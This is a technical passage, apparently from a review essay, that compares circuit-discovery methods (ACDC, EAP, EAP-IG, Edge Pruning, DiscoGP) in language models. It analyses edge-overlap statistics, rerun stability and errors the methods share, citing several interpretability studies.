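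Kappa's chance baseline is rather lenient because it treats every edge as equally likely to enter a circuit. Methods based on patching tend to give high scores to edges that carry very different values on the two prompts, whether or not those values matter much to the task. If two methods picked edges at random from the same tenth of the graph, circuits holding 2.8% of all edges would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.16, compared with 0.014 if they picked from the whole graph. A kappa well above zero therefore rules out uniform random selection, but it could still result from a crude preference that both methods share.

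Hanna and colleagues use a significance test with a similar idea of chance. For circuits of $K$ and $n$ components in a graph of $N$, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly $k$:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Adding up these probabilities from the observed overlap upwards gives the probability of sharing at least that many. The same formula works for edges, but there are so many edges that even a trivial overlap can be statistically significant. Two random circuits, each with 325 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, would share about three. The probability of sharing 15 or more is roughly one in a million, yet the Jaccard overlap at 15 would still be only 0.02.

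### Circuits of different sizes

Two circuits of different sizes can't have a Jaccard overlap of 1. If one has $a$ edges and the other has $b > a$, they share at most $a$ edges, so their overlap is at most $a/b$.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) report an extreme case from running several members of the EAP family on indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B. EAP-IG-inputs returned 7 edges, while the simpler variant that averages the slopes at the clean and corrupted ends returned 448. The Jaccard overlap was low, at 0.016, but this is the highest possible value for circuits of these sizes (7/448), so the larger circuit must contain all 7 edges.

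Their results on the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned version of the same model include a less obvious case. Two runs of EAP-IG-inputs, one with resampled values and one with averages, returned circuits of 16 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.571. This is again the highest overlap possible for circuits of these sizes (16/28), so the smaller circuit lies entirely within the larger one.

Containment has no such ceiling, but it favours large circuits. A circuit that holds 30% of the graph contains about 30% of any other circuit by chance alone. Hanna and colleagues saw a similar effect when comparing circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small. Their circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") was much larger than the rest, so containment made it look more similar to other circuits, such as the one for Greater-Than, than their performance tests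 supported.

Comparing circuits with the same number of edges avoids these problems. But a size that is enough for one method may be too small for the other, as happened in the Pythia study.

### Shared components and shared edges

Some studies compare two circuits by their attention heads and MLP blocks instead of their edges. This nearly always gives a higher overlap, because a component belongs to a circuit if any of its edges does. Two circuits can therefore share a head even if they have none of its edges in common.

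The measured overlap between two circuits can depend heavily on whether it is computed over heads or edges. Each attention head in GPT-2 small has at least 412 edges, so a random 1% of the graph's edges has at most about a 1.6% chance ($0.99^{412}$) of missing a given head. Two random circuits of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.97 over heads and 0.005 over edges.

Real circuits concentrate on fewer heads, so the gap is smaller. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Every pair of tasks had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, while the edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Three versions of Greater-Than had component overlaps of at least 0.6, but edge overlaps of around 0.4.

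A circuit with high component overlap can also be completely unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification, and its faithfulness was zero. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

How the graph is defined also affects overlap, for a similar reason. If one method selects an edge into a head's query and another selects the edge from the same source into that head's key, the methods disagree unless the graph merges the two inputs, as the Pythia study's graph does. An edge overlap of 0.4 in that graph therefore isn't directly comparable with 0.4 in the usual GPT-2 graph.

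### Comparing rankings

EAP and EAP-IG score every edge, so researchers can compare their full rankings before choosing a circuit size. One common measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of edge pairs that the two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Most pairs of edges in a ranking are irrelevant to the circuit. If a circuit contains the top 1% of edges, both edges are left out in about 98% of pairs ($0.99^2$). Two methods could therefore have a high rank correlation but choose quite different circuits. This helps explain how EAP's full ranking could be closer to the exact patching results than EAP-IG's, even though EAP-IG's circuits were often more faithful.

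Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the top $n$ edges two rankings have in common, divided by $n$. This is the shared fraction $s$ for circuits chosen by top-$k$. It ignores edges below the top $n$ and counts all those within it equally. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits of about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact patching circuits than EAP-IG's did, but were much less faithful than EAP-IG's. Hanna and colleagues think EAP's circuits were less faithful probably because they lacked the essential edge from the input to the first MLP block.

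Neither measure works directly for ACDC, which keeps or removes each edge without producing a usable ranking. To compare ACDC with another method, researchers have to compare sets of edges or check where the edges ACDC kept fall in the other method's ranking.

### ACDC against EAP and EAP-IG

For each of their 75 ACDC circuits for the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues computed EAP and EAP-IG scores on the same model and dataset, using ten steps for EAP-IG. They then kept as many top-scoring edges as ACDC had kept. Because the circuits were equal in size, their Jaccard overlap could reach 1.

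The table gives the averages for each model. The chance overlap, shared fraction and kappa come from applying the formulas above to those averages, so they are approximate.

| Model | Edges in circuit | Chance Jaccard | EAP–ACDC Jaccard | EAP–ACDC kappa | EAP-IG–ACDC Jaccard | EAP-IG–ACDC shared fraction | EAP-IG–ACDC kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.594 | 0.63 | 0.598 | 75% | 0.64 |
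| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.379 | 0.49 | 0.416 | 59% | 0.53 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.307 | 0.45 | 0.323 | 49% | 0.46 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.315 | 0.43 | 0.361 | 53% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.252 | 0.39 | 0.281 | 44% | 0.42 |

The circuits found by different methods overlap far more than random edge sets would. Even in Pythia-1.4b, EAP-IG and ACDC share about 44% of their edges, compared with about 3% expected by chance. But more than half of each circuit is missing from the other. Adding integrated gradients to EAP increased its raw overlap with ACDC in every model, but by at most 0.05.

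The Jaccard overlap falls from 0.60 in Pythia-70m, the smallest model, to 0.28 in Pythia-1.4b, the largest, partly because fewer edges match by chance. ACDC keeps nearly a third of the edges in Pythia-70m, so two methods would often pick the same edge by accident. The circuits in Pythia-1.4b hold a smaller share of the graph, which would have lowered the overlap to about 0.48 even if kappa had stayed at 0.64. Chance agreement therefore doesn't explain most of the decline.

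Model size may not be the cause of that remaining decline. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.90 between model size and EAP-IG's overlap with ACDC, but across only five models. The exception to the trend is Pythia-1b, which has more parameters than Pythia-410m but a higher overlap. Its graph has only 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581 for Pythia-410m, and its circuits make up a larger share of the graph. Ranking the models by that share matches their ranking by overlap exactly, for both EAP and EAP-IG. Five models are too few to separate the two explanations, so it would be premature to conclude that methods inevitably disagree more as models grow.

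Some of the disagreement in the three larger models may also come from differences in the prompts, especially since ACDC doesn't fully reproduce its own circuits on new prompts. ACDC's implementation uses only one batch, which contained 256 prompts for the two smallest models but 128, 96 and 64 for the other three. In those three, EAP-IG's scores came from different data than ACDC's circuits did.

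The pairwise averages also don't determine how many edges all three methods share. In Pythia-70m, EAP and EAP-IG each recover about 75% of ACDC's edges, so at least 49% of ACDC's edges must appear in all three circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, they recover 40% and 44%, so the two sets of recovered edges need not overlap. The actual three-way overlap is probably well above the minimum, because EAP and EAP-IG are so similar.

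### Only one of the circuits works

The bigger problem is performance. At ACDC's circuit size, EAP-IG's circuits keep very little of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's keep most of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tried ten sizes, from a tenth of ACDC's edge count to five times it, and noted the smallest at which EAP-IG kept at least half of the model's accuracy:

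| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at ACDC's size | Size at which EAP-IG passes 50% of the model's accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at that size | Highest possible Jaccard overlap at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% | 1.5× | 36% | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 15% | 2× | 49% | 0.50 |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 9% | 3× | 58% | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 6% | 3× | 58% | 0.33 |
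| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 2% | 5× | 60% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts the circuit gets right, so Pythia-70m's circuit accuracies should be compared with the full model's average of 49%. The last column gives the highest overlap possible given the circuits' unequal sizes, which is one divided by the size multiple.

The published overlaps in the larger models are therefore between a circuit that performs the task and one that mostly doesn't. Bayat Makou and colleagues take the low overlap as further evidence that different sets of edges can implement the same computation. I don't think it adds much to the stronger evidence elsewhere in their study, because a circuit with 2% accuracy doesn't implement that computation.

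An EAP-IG circuit can share 44% of ACDC's edges and still get almost nothing right, because one missing edge can cut a path that many others depend on. This was more likely here because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the top-scoring edges without checking that they formed connected paths, whereas Hanna and colleagues' greedy search always adds edges that lead to the output. A greedy EAP-IG circuit of the same size might have worked better and overlapped more with ACDC's.

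The version of EAP-IG could also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC through AutoCircuit, a library with its own form of integrated gradients, which blends every component's current output with its corrupted output simultaneously. Hanna and colleagues found this version less faithful than their own on every task they tried except indirect object identification. If the Pythia scores came from AutoCircuit's version, part of the poor performance may be specific to that library.

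### Which edges the methods disagree about

The disagreement is uneven across the edges in ACDC's circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted these edges by how many of the five word-frequency conditions they appeared in, then looked up each edge's rank in EAP-IG. An EAP-IG circuit of the same size as ACDC's would include any edge whose rank is no larger than ACDC's edge count. The first two columns below follow from their figures, and the third repeats the shared fraction from above.

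| Model | Edges ACDC selected in all five conditions | Edges ACDC selected in only one | All of ACDC's edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 80% | 41% | 75% |
| Pythia-160m | 74% | 27% | 59% |
| Pythia-410m | 68% | 22% | 49% |
| Pythia-1b | 73% | 24% | 53% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 72% | 16% | 44% |

*Share of ACDC's edges that EAP-IG also ranks within a circuit of the same size.*

EAP-IG includes roughly 70–80% of the edges that ACDC selects every time, whatever the size of the model. Correcting these shares for chance as kappa does, with $(s-p)/(1-p)$, gives 0.67 to 0.71 in all five models, with no downward trend. However, these edges make up 74% of ACDC's circuit in Pythia-70m but only 27% in Pythia-1.4b. The overall overlap falls largely because ACDC's circuits in the larger models contain more edges that it selects only under some conditions, and EAP-IG ranks many of those edges low.

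This pattern makes the disagreement look less worrying, but it isn't very surprising. Edges that ACDC selects every time probably have large effects, and any method that estimates patching effects should find those edges more easily.

In the same ranking for Pythia-1.4b, the median edge that ACDC selected in only one condition comes at a position 3.25 times the circuit's size. An EAP-IG circuit with five times as many edges as ACDC's would therefore contain more than half of those edges and at least 72% of the ones ACDC always selects. By chance, it would contain only 14% of either group. Most of ACDC's circuit probably lies inside the EAP-IG circuit that performs the task moderately well, although their Jaccard overlap can't exceed 0.2 because the EAP-IG circuit is five times as large.

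### Overlap within the EAP family

Méloux and colleagues compared four methods that differ only in where they take the gradient: EAP, the input and activation versions of EAP-IG, and one that averages the slopes at the two ends. For each model and task, they reported each circuit's overlap with a "median circuit", a central member of the set. That figure gives the overlap between two methods only when one of them returned the median circuit. EAP-IG-inputs returned it, with resampled values and summed scores, in the four cases below.

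| Model and task | Edges from EAP-IG-inputs | EAP | EAP-IG-activations | Average of the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | 20 | 0.39 (9 of 12) | 0.04 (1 of 5) | 0.70 (16 of 19) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object identification | 7 | 0.40 (4 of 7) | 0.04 (5 of 117) | 0.02 (7 of 448) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 26 | 0.35 (11 of 16) | 0.42 (16 of 28) | 0.35 (11 of 16) |
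| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 25 | 0.54 (15 of 18) | 0.53 (17 of 24) | 0.58 (15 of 16) |

*Jaccard overlap with EAP-IG-inputs. The brackets give the number of the other circuit's edges that EAP-IG-inputs also selected, which follows from the reported sizes and overlaps.*

The bracketed counts show more agreement than the Jaccard values do. In GPT-2 small, 9 of EAP's 12 edges are also in the EAP-IG-inputs circuit, although the Jaccard overlap between the two circuits is only 0.39. For subject–verb agreement in the instruction-tuned model, the circuit from the average of the two ends has only one edge that the EAP-IG-inputs circuit lacks.

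The activation version is the exception in GPT-2 small, where it shares one edge with the input version. The two versions should differ when a model has redundant routes, and this task is known for its backup heads. But the activation version returned only five edges, so the small overlap is weak support for that explanation.

With circuits this small, changing a single edge also shifts the overlap a lot. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers its Jaccard overlap with the original from 1 to 0.75. In GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and the version that averages the two ends all returned the same single edge, so their overlap was 1. EAP-IG-activations returned 21 edges that didn't include it, so its overlap with the others was 0. Its circuit matched the full model's answers about as often as the single-edge circuit did.

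Many of the circuits don't work, as in the Pythia study. The Llama circuits in the table gave a different answer from the full model on 59–80% of prompts. The GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification did so on only 10–11% of prompts, so the first row is the most informative about methods that have found something useful.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the EAP variants "are not converging on the same circuit". This is true of the complete edge sets, but some of their lowest overlaps come from changing several settings at once or from comparing circuits of very different sizes. For example, they report an overlap of 0.086 on Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned model between two circuits that both came from EAP-IG-inputs. The disagreement comes from the settings, since one run used the median score across prompts and resampled values, while the other used summed scores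 and averages.

### Learned masks and the remaining gaps

None of these overlap comparisons includes a learned mask. This is a serious gap because agreement between a mask and ACDC would be more informative than agreement between EAP and EAP-IG.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, Edge Pruning finds circuits in GPT-2 that are as faithful as those from ACDC and EAP but have less than half as many edges. That size difference alone keeps the Jaccard overlap below 0.5, even if the larger circuit contains every edge in the smaller one. A low value would therefore be hard to interpret without also knowing what share of each circuit's edges appears in the other.

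Edge Pruning offers a way to avoid the problem that affected EAP-IG. It trains towards a target size, so researchers could set the target to ACDC's edge count and use the same corrupted prompts for both methods. If both circuits then performed the task, researchers could measure the overlap between two working circuits of equal size, which wasn't possible for the larger models in the Pythia study.

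The table lists the pairs of methods for which these three studies report an overlap, along with some important pairs for which they don't.

| Pair of methods | Task | Models | Edge overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | Literal Sequence Copying | Five Pythia models | 0.25–0.59 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | Literal Sequence Copying | Five Pythia models | 0.28–0.60 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
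| EAP and EAP-IG-inputs | Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39–0.40 | Méloux and colleagues |
| EAP and EAP-IG-inputs | Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small, two Llama-3.2-1B models | 0.35–0.54, and 1 for the single-edge circuits | Méloux and colleagues |
| EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations | Both of the above | GPT-2 small, two Llama-3.2-1B models | 0–0.53 | Méloux and colleagues |
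| EAP or EAP-IG, and exact patching | Six tasks | GPT-2 small | Varies with circuit size | Hanna and colleagues |
| ACDC and exact patching | – | – | None | – |
| Edge Pruning or DiscoGP, and ACDC, EAP or EAP-IG | – | – | None | – |
| Edge Pruning and DiscoGP | – | – | None | – |

All the evidence on ACDC comes from one copying task in one family of models. Copying relies on a few well-understood kinds of attention head, so agreement between the methods might differ on a task that uses the model's factual knowledge. The Llama results extend the EAP comparisons to a newer architecture, but most of those circuits fail to reproduce the model's answers. These studies provide almost no overlap figures for working circuits of equal size from clearly different methods.

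## How far one method agrees with itself when rerun

Rerun overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the circuits that one method returns when a seed, a data sample or an arbitrary setting changes. Researchers need it to judge how much of the disagreement between two methods is noise that either method would show on its own. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, EAP-IG's circuits overlap with ACDC's by only 0.28, but ACDC's own circuits for the same task overlap with each other by only 0.385 when it runs on fresh prompts.

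Rerun overlap isn't a strict upper limit on the overlap with another method. Suppose a task depends on 100 edges, and each run of a noisy method finds a random 80 of them plus 20 irrelevant ones. Two runs share about 64 edges, so their Jaccard overlap is 64/136, or 0.47. A noise-free method that returned exactly the right 100 edges would share 80 with each run, which gives a higher overlap of 0.67 (80/120). In general, if methods A and B have the same target and differ only through random noise, the fraction of edges they share is roughly

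$$s_{AB} \approx \sqrt{s_{AA}\, s_{BB}}$$

where $s_{AA}$ and $s_{BB}$ are the fractions that each method shares with its own reruns. For the noisy and noise-free methods this gives $\sqrt{0.64 \times 1} = 0.8$. If both methods are equally noisy, the expected overlap between them is the same as the rerun overlap, and a much lower value suggests that they really are selecting different edges.

### ACDC on fresh prompts

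Bayat Makou and colleagues made three datasets per condition, drawing new words for each and building 1,500 new prompts from them. This allows 15 comparisons per model between circuits from ACDC runs that differ only in the sample. The ratios below are calculated from the published averages. For the last column, both overlaps are first converted to kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Model | ACDC rerun overlap | EAP-IG–ACDC overlap | Ratio | Ratio of kappas |
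|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.598 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.416 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.323 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.361 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.281 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

In every model, the overlap between EAP-IG and ACDC is about three-quarters of the overlap between reruns of ACDC. Both overlaps fall by about half from the smallest model to the largest, though both are higher in Pythia-1b than in Pythia-410m. The two methods therefore don't seem to agree less in larger models after accounting for how much ACDC varies between reruns.

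The ratio probably overstates how similar the two methods are, because the reruns used different data while the comparison between methods used the same dataset for both. Running EAP-IG on one dataset and ACDC on another would probably lower their overlap. ACDC has almost no randomness, so rerunning it on identical prompts in the same order should give an overlap close to 1, and the ratio would then be close to the raw overlap between the methods. ACDC's small batches in the three larger models may also have made its reruns less similar.

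EAP-IG gives low ranks to most of the edges that ACDC fails to reproduce. Of the edges that ACDC selected in only one of the five word-frequency conditions, 87–93% appeared in just one of the three datasets. Of those it selected in all five, 57–82% appeared in all three datasets. Much of the disagreement between the methods is therefore over edges that a second ACDC run would probably have dropped.

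Most of the difference between circuits from different word-frequency conditions also appears between reruns on the same condition. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different conditions overlap by 0.366, and circuits from the same condition overlap by 0.385. This gap is statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeds 0.032. Low overlap between conditions is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model copies rare and common words in different ways.

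ACDC's circuits averaged 99–102% of their original accuracy on prompts from a different draw. Low overlap between reruns therefore doesn't mean that the individual circuits fail at the task.

### A different visiting order and different names

ACDC can return a different circuit even if the prompts stay the same. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary, but ACDC has to visit them in some order. Chen and colleagues varied this order for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, keeping the threshold fixed and still working backwards through the layers. With resample ablation, the circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, 174 appeared in every run.

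If two average-sized circuits shared only those 174 edges, their Jaccard overlap would be 0.33 (174/532). Typical pairs must overlap more, since many of the other edges appear in several runs. The visiting order can therefore change roughly half of an ACDC circuit on this task. Redundancy should produce this variation, because ACDC removes whichever of two interchangeable edges it tests first. The circuits still chose the right name on about 91% of prompts.

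Zero ablation made the circuits much larger and less consistent. They had about 2,195 edges on average, and of the 6,951 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 302 appeared in all of them.

EAP has no visiting order and no random seed, so Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, replacing pairs like John and Mary with others of the same token length. EAP still returned different circuits. The average overlap between them fell as the circuits grew, even though larger circuits share more edges by chance. This is probably because the strongest edges have clearly separated scores, while lower-ranked edges have similar scores, so their order changes easily.

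Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that EAP doesn't find a stable mechanism. The result is less informative than the one for ACDC, because EAP's circuits performed much worse than ACDC's at the same size. Instability in circuits that don't work may reflect EAP's estimates more than the model.

### Edge Pruning with different seeds

Learned masks depend by design on a random seed, which sets the switches' starting values and the noise that training adds at every step. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with several seeds and two losses: the standard KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and a task-specific cross-entropy like DiscoGP's.

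| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Average edges per circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Full distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Indirect object identification | Task only | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Python documentation strings | Full distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.3% |
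| Python documentation strings | Task only | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.8% |

These overlaps are for the least similar pair of runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages for Pythia. But the difference between the two losses is large on both tasks.

A loss over the full distribution is more restrictive than a task loss. Suppose four edges, A to D, all promote the right name, and any two are enough to bring its probability close to the full model's. A task loss is nearly the same for all six pairs, so the seed determines which pair survives. Suppose the edges also shift the score of an unrelated word by +3, −1, +2 and −2, for a total of +2 in the full model. Only A and B together reproduce that shift, so a full-distribution loss favours that pair whatever the seed.

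The more stable circuit isn't necessarily a better account of the task. In the example, A and B are selected because of their effect on a word unrelated to the task. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that the KL loss retains edges that preserve the model's general output. The KL circuits are larger than the task-loss circuits and less accurate, particularly on documentation strings. Researchers can therefore raise rerun overlap by requiring a closer match to the full model, but this also changes which circuit they are looking for.

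### How small changes in scores become different circuits

Méloux and colleagues looked for the source of instability in the EAP family. They first used exact patching in GPT-2 small to measure each edge's effect on each prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean, so effects varied considerably even without approximation. EAP's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

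This variation alone doesn't make a circuit unstable, because researchers average the scores over many prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the error in the average is ten times smaller than the spread between prompts, or about 5% of the mean for exact patching and 10% or more for EAP. Méloux and colleagues argue that the later steps amplify the variation, when researchers combine noisy scores from a finite dataset and then make a yes-or-no decision about each edge.

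If a circuit keeps the top 100 edges, and the edges ranked 81st to 120th all score within a few per cent of the cutoff, small errors can reorder those 40 edges almost at random. Two runs will then share the top 80 edges but only about 10 of the other 20, so their Jaccard overlap is about 0.82 (90/110) even though no score moved much. Removing disconnected edges can increase the difference, because losing one edge can disconnect several others.

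ACDC also makes a yes-or-no decision about removing each edge, and each removal affects later tests. Méloux and colleagues expect similar amplification in other methods but measured it only in the EAP family.

They tested three changes to the data. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts with replacement from the original dataset, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The other two changes were generating a new dataset and paraphrasing the prompts. They averaged the results for EAP-IG over GPT-2 small and two Llama-3.2-1B models:

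| Change | Average overlap between runs | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues take this as evidence that the general mechanism holds up better under changes in wording than under sampling noise. That is doubtful, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The circuits' error rates also differ sharply (for indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, they were 66% with bootstrap samples and 15% with new datasets), so something else about the data or the set-up probably differed.

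The averages also include GPT-2 small's single-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement, which was the same in every run and so scored a perfect 1. Leaving it out lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50. Many of the other circuits are very small, so a difference of just a few edges can change their overlap scores a lot.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their bootstrap results, only the single-edge circuit meets this threshold, and the highest overlap for any other circuit is 0.69. Several of their results for new datasets and paraphrased prompts exceed 0.8, including 0.88 and 0.89 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Rerunning ACDC on new datasets in Pythia-70m gave an overlap of 0.795, just below the threshold.

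### Changing the method's settings

Bootstrap overlap is also a benchmark for comparing variants within the EAP family. Each ratio in the table is a variant's overlap with EAP-IG-inputs divided by EAP-IG's bootstrap overlap for the same model and task. As before, the ratios are calculated from published figures, and the reruns change the data while the comparisons between variants keep it fixed.

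| Model and task | EAP-IG bootstrap overlap | Ratio for EAP | Ratio for EAP-IG-activations | Ratio for the average of the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object identification | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

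In GPT-2 small, averaging the slopes at the two ends gives a circuit about as close to EAP-IG's as another EAP-IG run on resampled data would be, so an overlap of 0.70 between the two variants is not evidence that they disagree. Resampling noise can't plausibly explain a ratio as low as the activation version's 0.06, though the difference in circuit size explains part of it. The Llama circuits mostly fail to reproduce the model's answers, so their ratios deserve less weight.

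For the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also jointly varied the resampling, the way of combining scores across prompts, the intervention, the estimator and the pruning. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 resulting circuits, so the results are far from random. Of these edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, but just 7 appeared in more than 80%.

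Replacing resampled values with averages changes what it means for an edge to matter, so a different circuit may be correct. The same applies to another experiment, in which Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at an intermediate strength. Changing the order of the heads or the random seed tests stability more cleanly, because it doesn't change what it means for an edge to matter.

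### Consistency from one prompt to the next

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied a related kind of consistency, across prompts, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the top 10% of components, then identified the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. With EAP-IG, these components made up a median of 88.6% of each single-prompt circuit. When they repeated the analysis with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, the median was 3.9%.

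These results don't come from reruns, which would average over many prompts and could be much more stable. But they show that consistency depends heavily on the size of the unit. A method has far fewer ways to vary when it selects from a few hundred components than from hundreds of thousands of neurons, so high overlap between components is weak evidence of high overlap between finer units. Li and Subramani didn't measure edges.

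They also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. RelP's component circuits were also fairly consistent between prompts, with a median of 78.4%. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Variation between prompts is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between these methods. In the Pythia study, by contrast, ACDC's own instability can account for much of its disagreement with EAP-IG.

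### Two runs and twenty runs

Researchers sometimes report the number of edges common to many runs divided by the number found in any of them. This figure isn't comparable with the overlap between two runs, because each additional run can only shrink the intersection and expand the union. If a method selects each of 100 edges with 90% probability, two runs will overlap by about 0.82. The figure for 20 runs will be about 0.12 even though the method is equally stable, because each edge has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 ($0.9^{20}$).

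Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP 20 times on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, changing only the random seed, and the runs show the same effect. They left out the extra penalty they used elsewhere to make the circuits differ.

| Runs included | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Common edges divided by all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 128 | 2,183 | 5.9% |
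| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 0.3% |

Chen and colleagues warn that researchers who try only a few seeds may mistake an overlap of around 20% for stability. The warning is fair, but comparing the 0.3% with a pairwise overlap, such as ACDC's 0.385 in Pythia-1.4b, can make DiscoGP look less stable than it is. DiscoGP's comparable figure is 18.5%, although the model and task differ.

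DiscoGP also selects a small group of edges far more reliably than the rest. Of the first run's 897 edges, the second run kept about a third, 64 remained in the intersection after five runs, and 20 remained after all twenty. If each later run had independently kept a third of the remaining edges, about ten would have been left after five runs and probably none after ten.

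## When methods agree because they share an error

An edge can appear in every run of every method and still be wrong, and every method can leave out an edge that matters. In the simplest case, the redundant pair from the discussion of EAP-IG, two edges carry $a$ and $b$, corruption changes both values from 1 to 0, and the metric is $\min(a+b, 1)$. The model depends on the pair, but patching one edge at a time and EAP both score each edge 0, so the two methods agree perfectly while missing the only edges that matter.

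The result is different if the task needs both edges, for instance if the metric is the product $ab$:

| Method | Either edge is enough: $\min(a+b, 1)$ | The task needs both edges: $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one edge at a time | Scores 0 and 0, keeps neither | Scores −1 and −1, keeps both |
| EAP | Scores 0 and 0, keeps neither | Scores −1 and −1, keeps both |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Scores −0.5 and −0.5, keeps both | Scores −0.5 and −0.5, keeps both |
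| ACDC | Keeps the edge it tests last | Keeps both |

Patching and EAP make the same error because both measure an edge's effect while the rest of the model is intact. EAP-IG keeps both edges whether either one is enough alone or both are needed, but its scores are the same in the two cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

The single edge that ACDC keeps is enough to hold the metric at 1, so the circuit works. But the full model doesn't depend on that edge, since ablating it alone changes nothing. Rerunning ACDC on new prompts wouldn't reveal this, because ACDC usually tests edges in a fixed order and would keep the same edge each time. Researchers would have to change the order, as Chen and colleagues did.

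Ablating edges two at a time would catch redundant pairs, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested a less compute-intensive method on whole components. It patches random subsets and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. If each subset includes each component with probability $p$, the method would score $a$ at $-p$ in the redundant case, because patching $a$ only matters when the subset also includes $b$. Kramár and colleagues treat a shift proportional to $p$ as a bias, since they want to estimate the effect of patching one component alone. For a redundant pair, that bias is the only sign that the component matters, but with $p = 0.01$ it is only a hundredth of the pair's joint effect.

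### Errors that come from shared inputs

Methods can also share an error because of choices researchers make before running them, such as the choice of corrupted prompt. Patching can't detect what the clean and corrupted prompts have in common, as with the opening words of the copying prompts. In one test, Kramár and colleagues asked for Barcelona's country in the clean prompt and Beijing's in the corrupted one. ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning would all leave out an edge that signals only that a country's name should come next. Leaving it out is correct if the aim is to find what distinguishes Spain from China, but not if it is to find everything the model needs to answer.

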